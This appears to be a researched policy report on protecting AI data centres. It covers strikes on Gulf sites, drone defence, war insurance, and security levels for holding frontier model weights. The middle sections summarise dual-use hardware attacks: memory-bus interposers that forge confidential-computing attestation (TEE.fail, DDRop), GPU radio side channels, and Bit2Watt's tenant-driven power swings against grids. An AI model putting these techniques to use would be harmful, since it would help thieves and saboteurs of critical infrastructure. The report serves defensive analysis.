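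The first phase can no longer be concealed, because Iran's armed forces published a map in April that claimed to show the site, and two of Reuters' sources confirmed the location. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts data centres with the B-1 bombers that the United States moved out of Britain in October 2026, when their base became dangerous. A data centre can't be moved in this way, so it has to withstand the danger where it is.

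### How much dispersal helps

Suppose a war has a 5 percent chance of breaking out in any year and would have a 60 percent chance of disabling each of three sites. Each site then has a 3 percent yearly chance of loss (0.05 × 0.6). Because the same war threatens all three, the yearly chance of losing them all is 0.05 × 0.6³, or about 1.1 percent. This is 400 times what it would be if the losses were independent (0.03³, or about 1 in 37,000). The 1.1 percent figure assumes that, once war has begun, losing one site does not make losing another more likely. If the sites share a grid or a cooling-water supply, the true figure is between 1.1 and 3 percent.

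Splitting a campus mainly changes how losses are distributed. A single campus has a 3 percent chance of losing all its capacity. If that capacity is split equally among three sites, the chance of losing all of it is 1.1 percent, but the chance of losing at least one site is 4.7 percent. The average loss is 3 percent of capacity in both cases.

A service that needs any two of the three sites, like AWS's file storage in the UAE, is slightly more likely to fail than it would be on a single campus. At least two sites would fail in 64.8 percent of wars, which makes the yearly risk 3.2 percent. Dispersal helps such a service only if each site is more likely than not to survive the war, so dispersal and hardening work much better together. If better protection halved each site's chance of failing in a war from 60 to 30 percent, the service's yearly risk would fall to 1.1 percent, and the yearly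 chance of losing all three sites would fall to about 0.14 percent.

Moving a site out of the war's reach helps even more. If the third site is abroad, with an unrelated 3 percent chance of failure, the chance of losing all three drops to 0.054 percent (0.05 × 0.6² × 0.03), a twentieth of the original figure. A network inside the UAE gets little of this benefit, because the whole country is within range of Iranian weapons. The mountains that might shelter the most sensitive data are partly in Ras Al Khaimah, which is roughly 100 kilometres from Iranian territory, closer than Abu Dhabi is.

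Laws can block the move abroad. Jabbour's *When data centres become targets* describes an Emirati insurance platform that wanted to shift its work out of the country after the March strikes but needed the regulator's approval, because local rules require insurance data to stay in the UAE. Jabbour suggests that governments create a temporary exemption for emergencies. Governments would have to write it before a war, since a customer may have less than a day between the first failure and the second.

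### What dispersal costs

Distance adds delay. A signal in glass fibre takes half a microsecond to travel between machines 100 metres apart and half a millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart. A person waiting for a chatbot's answer would not notice the extra half a millisecond. Training is more sensitive to delay, because chips working in lockstep wait for every exchange of results.

The amount of data sent between sites can matter more than the delay. Suppose two sites must exchange 2 terabytes after every ten-second training step, over a link that carries 10 terabits, or 1.25 terabytes, a second. The exchange takes 1.6 seconds, so training takes 16 percent longer if the chips sit idle during it. Engineers can reduce this slowdown by sending data while the chips continue to calculate, or by synchronising less often. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres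 in 2023, so a large training run can span several sites. Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* predicts lower performance, longer construction and higher costs for a dispersed UAE project but gives no figures.

Splitting a campus into several sites also lengthens the perimeter to be guarded. A square campus of 26 square kilometres has a perimeter of about 20 kilometres, while five square sites with the same total area have a combined perimeter of about 46 kilometres. Each site needs its own guards, grid connection and air defences, and an attacker can choose the least protected one.

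Spare capacity is the largest expense. Jabbour cites an average construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt in the United States, so a 100-megawatt standby site would cost nearly $1.2 billion to build. Equipping it with AI servers would add more than twice that amount, at Epoch AI's prices. The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI computing by 2030 to close its security gaps, but only $2 billion for cyber and physical defences. Cost is one reason an owner might prefer to protect an existing site before building a second one.

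### Burial, concrete and spare parts

A deep tunnel can protect computers from weapons that would wreck a data centre on the surface, and operators in the United States, China and Europe have put data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves. Hendrycks and colleagues consider underground construction impractical for the largest AI sites because it would take three to five times as long as building on the surface. At that rate, an 18-month project would take four and a half to seven and a half years. That delay might be acceptable for a small military data centre but not for a company competing to train its next model.

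Burying a data centre also leaves part of its cooling system exposed. The heat has to reach the surface, and a 100-megawatt hall needs about 2.4 tonnes of water every second if the water warms by 10°C on its way through the computers. The pipes lead to outdoor coolers, which a drone can hit. An attacker who destroys the coolers can stop the computers without reaching the tunnel, although the machines and stored data are more likely to survive.

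Thick concrete on the surface protects best against near misses. For explosions of the same type, the distance at which the blast reaches a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight. A 50-kilogram warhead 10 metres from a wall therefore produces the same peak pressure as a 500-kilogram warhead at about 21.5 metres, though the larger blast lasts longer and can do more damage. A wall designed to withstand a drone exploding nearby may fail when a cruise missile explodes twice as far away.

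Rooftop equipment needs separate protection. In *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, Ernst recommends tensioned cables above cooling units, mesh cages around generators and concrete enclosures for vital electrical equipment. These are meant to make a drone explode a few metres from its target. Ernst says the drones in Bahrain were aimed at cooling and rooftop equipment. AWS's public notices do not confirm this, but the advice does not depend on it. Mesh must let enough air through to avoid reducing cooling.

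Spare parts shorten the outage after a successful attack. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a site that loses its only one may stay offline long after the building has been repaired. A spare is most useful if it is stored far enough from the original that the same fire cannot destroy both. The same applies to pumps, switchgear and the controllers that restart the chillers.

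### Jamming and interception

Jamming drowns out a drone's radio link or satellite navigation. It works well against a small drone that needs a pilot's commands, but much less well against one that follows a stored route using its own sensors. It also has little effect on ballistic missiles, so a site in the Gulf needs interceptors too.

Interceptors can be effective and still let enough weapons through to disable a site. If a defence stops each of 20 drones with 90 percent probability, an average of two get through, and the chance of stopping all 20 is only 12 percent (0.9²⁰). Firing a second interceptor at each drone raises the chance of stopping it to 99 percent, if the two shots are independent, and the chance of stopping all 20 to 82 percent. But the defender would need up to 40 interceptors for a single raid, and the attacker may be able to build drones faster than the defender can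 replace interceptors. Drones that are shot down can also cause damage when they fall. Clancy and Naugle attribute the March damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States

American operators cannot copy the air defences planned for the UAE. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a felony, and the Federal Communications Commission bans private jammers. Ernst wrote in mid-2026 that private companies may detect drones but not disable them. The federal departments of Homeland Security, Justice and Defense, and a few other designated bodies, may disable drones in defined circumstances. In December 2025 Congress extended this power to state and local police with federal training and certification, but Ernst expects most local forces to need years to build the capability.

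A guard who spots a hostile drone must therefore call somebody else, and has little time to do so, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers three kilometres in 108 seconds. Detection still gives staff a chance to get away from the roof and start backup equipment. It is less reliable against the more dangerous drones, because the cheapest sensors pick up an identification signal that an attacker can switch off. Radar does not need the signal, but it requires a clear line of sight and careful tuning.

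The Federal Aviation Administration has proposed letting owners of critical sites apply for drone restrictions over their property. Public comments were due by 6 July 2026. A restriction would make it easier to prosecute a careless hobbyist but would not allow the owner to disable a drone. Data centre owners would also have to show that their sites qualify. The US government recognises 16 sectors of critical infrastructure, and the American Security Project notes that data centres are not a sector of their own.

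### Insurance against war

Ordinary property insurance excludes war, commonly through a clause that rules out losses caused directly or indirectly by invasion, foreign enemies or hostilities, whether or not war has been declared. Insurers can cover fires because few of their customers' buildings burn in the same year, but a war can destroy many at once. The 400-fold error in the three-site example would ruin an insurer that had covered all three sites.

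Owners who want cover for war on land must buy it separately, as part of political violence insurance. Insurers cap what they will pay and can raise the price or withdraw when the policy ends. To set the price, they start with the expected loss, which for a $3.9 billion building with a 3 percent yearly chance of destruction is $117 million a year. They then add their costs and a charge for the risk of many claims at once. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an April report by the news site Semafor that the cost of war insurance in the Gulf had risen by 1,900 percent, to 20 times its earlier level. An owner who had paid 0.05 percent of that building's value, or about $2 million a year, would pay $39 million after such a rise.

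Terrorism insurance is a separate product, often with government support, so a claim may depend on whether an arsonist acted for a political group or a foreign army. Cyberattacks raise similar disputes. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a war exclusion did not excuse insurers from paying the drug company Merck for damage from NotPetya, malicious software that the US government attributed to Russia's military. By then Lloyd's of London had told its insurers to exclude severe state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. An AI company might therefore be uninsured if a foreign state used a cyberattack to covertly sabotage its training run.

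Tenants' insurance for lost business commonly carries the same war exclusion as the building's insurance, and their contracts may also excuse the operator from liability for acts of war. The American Security Project found no framework that settles who is liable when a conflict disrupts American-linked sites abroad.

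## Laboratory tests of attacks that need access to the hardware

Fences and interceptors don't stop a technician who has permission to open the rack. Controlled experiments are the main public evidence of what such a person could do to a running server. In the most important ones, university researchers put cheap electronics between a processor and its memory and defeated the technology that cloud customers use to keep their data from the operator.

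### How confidential computing protects a tenant

Encryption can protect a file on a drive or in a cable, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever controls the computer can then read the data from memory. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the operator's software never receives. Intel's SGX protects part of a program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud tenant rents. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Schneier (2025) describes the aim as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

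The tenant also needs evidence that a distant machine is protected, which attestation provides. At launch, the processor computes a short fingerprint of the software, which changes if the software is altered. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The tenant checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the expected one and only then sends the key that unlocks the model weights. Anyone who steals the signing key can therefore make an unprotected machine appear protected.

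Nvidia extends the protection to its GPUs, the accelerators that run most AI models. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its links to the processor and to other GPUs. The tenant checks one attestation from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after both checks succeed.

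### Tapping the memory

The weak point is the connection between the processor and its memory modules. Intel's older SGX chips for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. To protect a terabyte on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted value. The processor also no longer checks whether a value it reads back is the latest one.

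An eavesdropper can use repetition in encrypted data to learn a secret without breaking the cipher. Suppose a program that signs messages repeatedly fetches one of 16 table entries, chosen each time by the next four bits of a 256-bit secret number. Each entry has its own recognisable encrypted form, so an eavesdropper who sees which one the program fetched learns four bits. After 64 fetches, the eavesdropper has the whole number.

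The researchers used interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its socket. A passive interposer only reads the signals passing through it, while an active one changes them. WireTap, a passive attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered the key an Intel server uses to sign its SGX attestations, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, an active attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, uses a board that behaves normally until the attacker flips a switch, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Both attacks worked only with DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

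In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the passive attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000 because they used second-hand equipment. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine with all its security updates installed. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the operator's software, but it did not stop this attack because the device reads the wires directly.

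*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented an active attack on DDR5 memory. The attack uses a board that makes the memory module discard chosen updates without the processor detecting it, so the processor keeps using old data that the attacker has prepared.

| Attack | Type and memory | Processors | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Passive, DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
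| Battering RAM (2025) | Active, DDR4 | Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Passive, DDR5 | Fifth-generation Intel Xeon, AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Active, DDR5 | Intel and AMD servers | $159 in parts | Forged TDX attestation, a victim's memory |

The costs exclude the researchers' labour, which is the larger expense for the first team to build a device. Copying a device takes much less labour, and the DDRop team has published its designs and code.

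The DDRop team switched a victim's TDX virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the operator's software read its memory. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, and the team then restored the original data so that the victim noticed nothing. A stronger, optional TDX setting blocks this, but an attacker can still give a backdoored machine the fingerprint of a trusted one. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

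By attacking a single computer, Chuang and colleagues obtained the master key shared by all the validating computers in Secret, a blockchain network. An AI company that used one decryption key for its weights at every site would take the same risk, because an attacker could steal the key from the least guarded site.

### What the attacks mean for GPUs

None of these teams read data out of a GPU. Chuang and colleagues instead forged the processor's attestation, then presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. They passed Nvidia's check while running workloads, including the front end of a language model, with no TEE protection. A tenant deceived in this way would send the attacker the key to the weights.

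A claim that a GPU is confidential is therefore only as reliable as the processor's attestation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models against the most capable states, notes that Blackwell relies on the processor's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. It calls for accelerators that can refuse the host access by themselves. Research that builds on attestation also depends on the hardware being sound. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting the properties of generative models, explicitly leaves out memory taps and swapped GPUs, so its signed statements are good evidence only if nobody has tampered with the hardware.

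### From the bench to a guarded hall

A researcher at a bench owns the server, can open it as often as necessary and can start again after a crash. An attacker in a data hall has to get the board into the right machine, which a remote hacker could not do, and also needs control of the server's system software, which a cleaner would not have. The operator's own staff could have both kinds of access, and so could a state that compels the operator to cooperate.

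Somebody has to switch the server off to fit the board, and monitoring should record the outage. But memory modules fail regularly, and in a hall with 500 memory repairs a year, it would be hard to distinguish a malicious outage from a routine repair using the logs alone. DDRop is also less conspicuous than earlier DDR5 taps, which had to slow the memory down. It runs at full speed, and after one short visit the attacker can do the rest through software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

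KU Leuven says that Battering RAM can work without leaving any trace, but an inspector could find the board by opening the server before the attacker removes it. No one has publicly confirmed the use of such a tap against a working data centre. The experiments show that the attack is possible and cheap, but they give no basis for estimating how often it would succeed unnoticed.

### The chip makers' replies

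Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that, when an attacker has physical access, its server memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. It had published this limit in 2021, and it declined to assign the attacks a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that position and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected, a wider range than the researchers tested. AMD also plans no fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, which list the attacks a product should withstand.

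Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products should cover. The chip makers disclosed in advance that their protections exclude physical attacks, but a tenant who hears that data is safe "even from the cloud provider" would not expect that. Chuang and colleagues point out that the chips rely on the operator for physical security, while many customers buy the protection so that they don't have to trust the operator. Confidential computing is still useful against remote hackers and against administrators who have only software access.

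The chip makers are less rigid about other flaws. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced updates, released from December 2025, for a flaw that also required physical access and that AMD also considered out of scope. Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, needs no physical access. AMD gave it a CVE and issued firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. Memory taps are harder to fix. Intel has indicated that an update cannot change the encryption engine in existing chips. Intel's integrity mode on newer Xeons helps against redirected addresses, but DDRop forged attestations with that mode on.

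Some services now check where a processor is before they trust it. Intel suggests that owners use platform certificates to show which machines they control. These checks stop outsiders from passing off their own servers as cloud machines, but they do little against an insider in an approved building, so the tenant must still rely on the operator's guards and staff vetting.

### Signals that leak from accelerators

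Chips emit faint radio signals that change with the work they do. ModelSpy, a 2026 study led by researchers at KAIST in South Korea, used an antenna to pick up these signals from GPUs up to six metres away and through walls. The team identified the layers of AI models with up to 97.6 percent accuracy, though accuracy may be lower at the greatest distance. Knowing the layers would help a competitor because they are part of a model's design, but it would not reveal the trained weights. In a hall with thousands of accelerators running at once, there would also be much more radio interference.

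A spy who can run software on the machine can send data out deliberately. In *Bit2Watt*, Ji, Pan and Xu (2026) made a GPU alternate between two patterns of power use, one for each binary digit, and read them with an antenna close to the equipment. They decoded more than 99 percent of the bits correctly. At ten milliseconds a bit, a terabyte of weights would take about 2,500 years to transmit, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. Protecting such short secrets is the main reason to consider shielding built to TEMPEST rules.

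### Workloads that disturb the power supply

Bit2Watt is mainly about sabotage. The attacker is an ordinary tenant who never visits the site and uses rented GPUs to make a data centre's electricity demand swing thousands of times a second. Ji and colleagues tested parts of this attack on hardware and simulated the rest.

The team measured six GPU models. The power draw of an Nvidia A100 running a purpose-built program could swing by 135 watts 5,000 times a second. Swings hidden inside ordinary model training reached 215 watts on the same chip, at up to 3,000 times a second, but the team could not control them precisely. In a room with about 100 GPUs, the team varied the supply voltage between 225 and 195 volts, and power use stayed almost constant. The GPUs must therefore draw about 15 percent more current at the lower voltage, which can push the voltage down further.

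The only full attack on hardware used six GPUs in an 8-kilowatt test system that drew about 40 percent of its electricity from simulated solar panels. The computers' power supplies filtered out much of the fast fluctuation, but the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) turned some of the disturbance into slower fluctuations that reached the supply side. Ripple in the UPS's internal voltage rose from 0.45 to 2.82 percent, above a manufacturer's suggested limit, but the test did not cause a blackout.

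The alarming figures come from simulations. In one, 1,000 perfectly synchronised GPUs ran on a 1-megawatt local system that got 90 percent of its power from sources such as solar panels. Distortion of the current reached 46.8 percent, compared with the relevant guideline of 13 percent. The system also became unstable, with oscillations growing instead of dying out. In a separate model of the European grid, a disturbance affecting 2 percent of demand spread until 81 percent of demand had lost power.

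Real machines are unlikely to synchronise perfectly, and small timing errors weaken the combined power swing. The printed formula for the simulated GPUs also falls to minus 150 kilowatts in part of each cycle, as if they were feeding electricity back into the grid. If the simulation used the formula as printed, each GPU's power swung by 400 watts, although that GPU model is rated at 350. The results illustrate a possible mechanism of attack but are not a reliable forecast of blackouts.

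Yu, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *AIDC Microgrid Vulnerability Assessment Under Computing-Power Coordinated Attacks*, simulated a weaker attacker who can only send demanding requests to an AI service. The requests alone could not reliably destabilise a data centre's local grid, but they could at certain times if the attacker had also tampered with the settings of the solar inverters. This result is compatible with Bit2Watt, whose attacker controls the GPUs directly, and suggests that operators should protect their inverters as well as watch their tenants. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss the fast power swings, because rack power meters in the Bit2Watt tests took only one reading a second. Dedicated sensors on the power line detected the attack much better.

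### Tamper-evident and tamper-responding enclosures

A tamper-evident enclosure, such as a case with numbered seals, shows when someone has opened it. It helps only if someone inspects the seals and can tell a genuine one from a copy. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors, often a mesh of fine wires around the electronics, and erases its keys when someone cuts or opens it. Banks have long used tamper-responding devices called hardware security modules to guard encryption keys.

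Accredited laboratories test cryptographic modules against FIPS 140-3, a US government standard with four levels. Level 2 requires that tampering leave evidence. At Level 3, a module must also erase its secrets if someone opens a cover or door, and at Level 4 it must detect penetration from any direction and cope with abnormal voltage and temperature. Thiergart and colleagues want at least Level 3 for devices that encrypt traffic between sites.

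Laboratories normally apply these tests to cards and small boxes, which are much easier to seal than an AI rack with coolant pipes and parts that need regular replacement. Every repair to a sealed rack would either set off the tamper response or require a way to disable it that an insider could abuse. A smaller device that holds only the weights may be more practical. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked developing such a tamper-proof module eighth in importance among AI security measures, and confidential computing fourth.

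Chip makers have begun to put sensors into the chip package. AMD's Versal TR chips, intended for defence systems, data centre networking and other uses, have a second piece of silicon bonded to the back. This piece monitors for physical attacks and stops the chip from starting if someone removes it, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. It covers the chip but not separate memory modules, so it would not by itself stop an interposer. AMD does not expect to have samples before the second half of 2027, and it cautions that tamper-resistant hardware is not tamper-proof.

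## Security levels for facilities that hold frontier models

Nobody has publicly documented a state breaking into an AI data centre to copy a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Experts who write security requirements for these sites therefore start by assuming an attacker with a certain number of people, amount of money and amount of time. They list the ways this attacker could get in, judge which would work, and require defences against those.

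### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) introduced the best-known scale of security levels. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and compiled 38 methods of stealing weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. The experts scored how feasible each method would be for each class, from 1 to 5. In general, a method that scores above 1 for a class requires a defence at the matching Security Level. If a method scores 1 for criminal gangs and 3 for an intelligence agency's routine operations, the defence first appears at Security Level 4 (SL4).

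| Level | Attacker a site should withstand | Examples of physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A cloud provider's ordinary data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guards, authorised entry only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, insiders | Sweeps for intruders and hidden devices, trial break-ins |
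| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | No one person or pair can reach the weights without further approval, no phones or laptops nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret material |

The same agency could carry out both SL4-class and SL5-class attacks. Leading states can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but they reserve SL5-class operations for a handful of targets.

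RAND describes seven physical routes to a model's weights. An attacker can sneak or talk their way into the server room, leave infected USB sticks for staff to find, or gain access to an employee's laptop in a hotel. More capable attackers can hack the cameras and door locks, or defeat the tamper protection on a chip. The last two routes are an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND gives precedents for most of the seven. Thieves posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's London office, and during the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country.

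The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, but they agreed less as the attackers became stronger. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Their opinions also varied more on physical intrusion, supply chains and spies than on ordinary hacking. The physical rules for SL5 are therefore among those the experts agreed on least. RAND presents its lists as a rough guide, not a complete standard.

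RAND asks for independent layers of defence to protect against unforeseen attacks, with each layer expected to hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of knowing a secret flaw in each layer, the chance of getting through them all is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. This calculation does not hold for an insider, just as it does not for the guards and doors of an ordinary data hall.

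### The attacker in the SL5 draft

In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data centre operators and former officials, published version 0.1 of a standard for the top level. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. This attacker has skills years ahead of public knowledge and uses infrastructure that a state has spent decades building. A budget of $1 billion is about 2.5 percent of the estimated cost of the New Carlisle campus.

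The group mainly has in mind companies that are close to fully automating AI research. Such a company's most valuable model may be one it never sells, because it is used mainly to design its successors. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch the protections on within six months of deciding to.

### Rooms built to keep secrets

The physical rules come mostly from those for a SCIF, a room or building made to US government specifications for handling highly classified information. Under the draft, every machine with a network path to protected models or secrets is in a Red Zone, which has no connection to the internet. A Black Zone may be in the same building but has no network path to them. Red Zones contain Weight Enclaves, smaller networks that hold the weights and the machines that use them directly.

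The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier. It must muffle conversation and normally has no windows. Pipes, ducts and cables may pass through it only if they leave no gap.

TEMPEST rules cover the signals that electronic equipment emits. Intelligence services have exploited such signals for decades. RAND describes how the CIA used microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to record the sound of a cipher machine. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding, filtered power lines and wired equipment only. Racks that process the most sensitive models also need shielded cabinets that weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. This shielding mainly protects short secrets such as encryption keys.

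Every entrance is a mantrap with sensors to detect a second person. Only staff with the highest internal clearance may enter without an escort, and even they may not enter alone. Everyone else, including a chip maker's repair technician, needs an escort at all times. If an alarm goes off, guards have five minutes to respond where secrets are kept in the open and 15 where they are locked in approved containers. That distinction made sense for paper, but weights in a running rack are hard to lock away, so the five-minute rule seems right for a working hall.

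The draft is stricter than ordinary SCIF practice in requiring enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone to travel in hardened, alarmed conduits even when it is encrypted.

### Why the building has to come first

Openings are the hardest part of a hall to shield. A round metal tube blocks radio waves below a frequency that depends on its width, and to block everything up to 10 gigahertz it must be less than about 17 millimetres across and several times as long as it is wide. Engineers therefore fill large air vents with a metal honeycomb of narrow tubes, which also resists airflow, so the fans and vents have to be bigger. In an air-cooled hall like those at New Carlisle, that would affect much of the building's design. Adding the honeycomb later would mean recalculating the cooling for a hall full of running chips.

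Chips have even longer lead times. According to the draft, buyers who want accelerators with stronger protection must ask for it before the chip maker finalises the design. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argues more generally that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only way to get it.

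### Slowing down a theft

At SL5, hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave limits how much data can leave per second. This limit is meant to work even if every other defence has failed and nobody has noticed. If the weights occupy 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, a thief using the link's full capacity needs 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days, to copy them. A thief who uses only a tenth of that capacity, to hide the weights in normal traffic, needs about 231 days, which gives the company more time to discover the theft.

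Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the limit. RAND suggests that, at SL4, the data leaving in a year should total no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size, though it says the threshold needs more research. For the same 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or 3.2 kilobytes a second, and a full copy would take 20 years. The limit of 1 megabyte a second is more than 300 times that rate.

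A rate limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second allows roughly 500 words of English a second, at six bytes a word. That would be enough for a research team that received only conclusions, but not for a public chatbot. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about rate limits, which some called extremely useful and others called ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately has to leave the facility. It does not protect a training method that fits on one page. IAPS makes the same distinction, noting that an engineer can memorise an idea but not terabytes of data.

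### Vetting the people inside

Companies have to rely more on screening and monitoring their staff to protect ideas and to guard against technicians with a valid pass. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a private version of the form that the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company also interviews applicants and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff in sensitive jobs must report foreign contacts, and those at the top accept restrictions that continue after they leave.

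A company can consult only sources lawfully open to it, so it may never learn what an intelligence agency knows about an applicant. The draft expresses doubt that private vetting is enough against its chosen attacker. It also leaves open how to screen people from other countries to the same standard, and how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois would permit. Screening before hiring is useful against a planted candidate but can do little about an honest engineer who is blackmailed two years later, which is one reason for the two-person rule.

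In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article also cites a report that officials had considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, until the industry objected. A ban would be simple to enforce, but it would exclude many of the people who build the models and would not stop citizens from taking bribes.

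### A narrower design and a broader programme

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible with the technology of the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described an SL5 facility that could be built with proven technology. The two statements are compatible because the newer design is much more limited, running only finished models on fixed software, with few connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

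The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and links them with data diodes, which carry data in only one direction, for example because one end has a light source but no light sensor. An outsider cannot send commands back through a diode that carries answers out. But a corrupted machine could still try to send weights out with the answers, so RAND also uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component does only what its specification allows. Such proofs are much more practical for a small, unchanging system than for a research cluster where engineers run new code every day. The SL5 draft also covers that cluster but expresses less confidence that it can be protected.

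IAPS interviewed or consulted 21 experts and addresses its proposals to governments. It recommends a security standard for AI data centres that starts with current best practice and rises in stages to defences against states. It also recommends public research funding, the sharing of incident reports between companies and governments, and a move away from Chinese components. These measures would slightly improve security at many sites, including those that never hold a frontier model, whereas RAND's design would protect a few sites very well. IAPS is also more concerned than RAND with equipment being tampered with before delivery, since a device hidden in a cooling or power unit would end up inside even a perfectly built SCIF.

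The first IAPS proposal is already under way. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaking signals. It recommended adapting a proven standard until a dedicated one exists. In July, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which builds on earlier work on supercomputers. The draft carries out a request in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop that month listed the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework (NIST, 2026), so builders may soon have several standards to choose from.

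### What developers say about themselves

AI companies usually describe security in terms of their own safety frameworks. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*), but most of these commitments are voluntary. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced protections against theft by most attackers, including limits on outbound data, but it excluded states that specifically target the company. These protections are closest to SL3 on RAND's scale, although Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders. Google DeepMind's framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but this does not show that its facilities meet those levels.

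Outside estimates have been similar or lower. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force put most labs at around SL2 to SL3. A study that year, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, concluded that neither the labs nor existing data centres could stop a state from stealing weights. Both sources advocate more spending on security, and their estimates are more than a year old and did not come from published inspections. Still, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also puts current best practice below SL5. According to MATS, a research training programme, the task force is now working with frontier labs on mock SL5 data centres, but the only publicly known SL5 sites are designs and prototypes.

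### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that outsiders broke in and stole the weights of a leading model. The nearest cases are two leaks that began with people who had legitimate access, so stronger physical barriers would not have prevented them. In 2023 someone put Meta's LLaMA model online after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. RAND counts these as one clear case, and arguably two, of a developer permanently losing control of a top model.

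The absence of a confirmed break-in is only weak evidence that none has happened, because state hackers often stay hidden for years and companies may not disclose breaches. IAPS notes that OpenAI did not notify the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the intruder had no link to a foreign government. Press reports said the intruder read employees' internal discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

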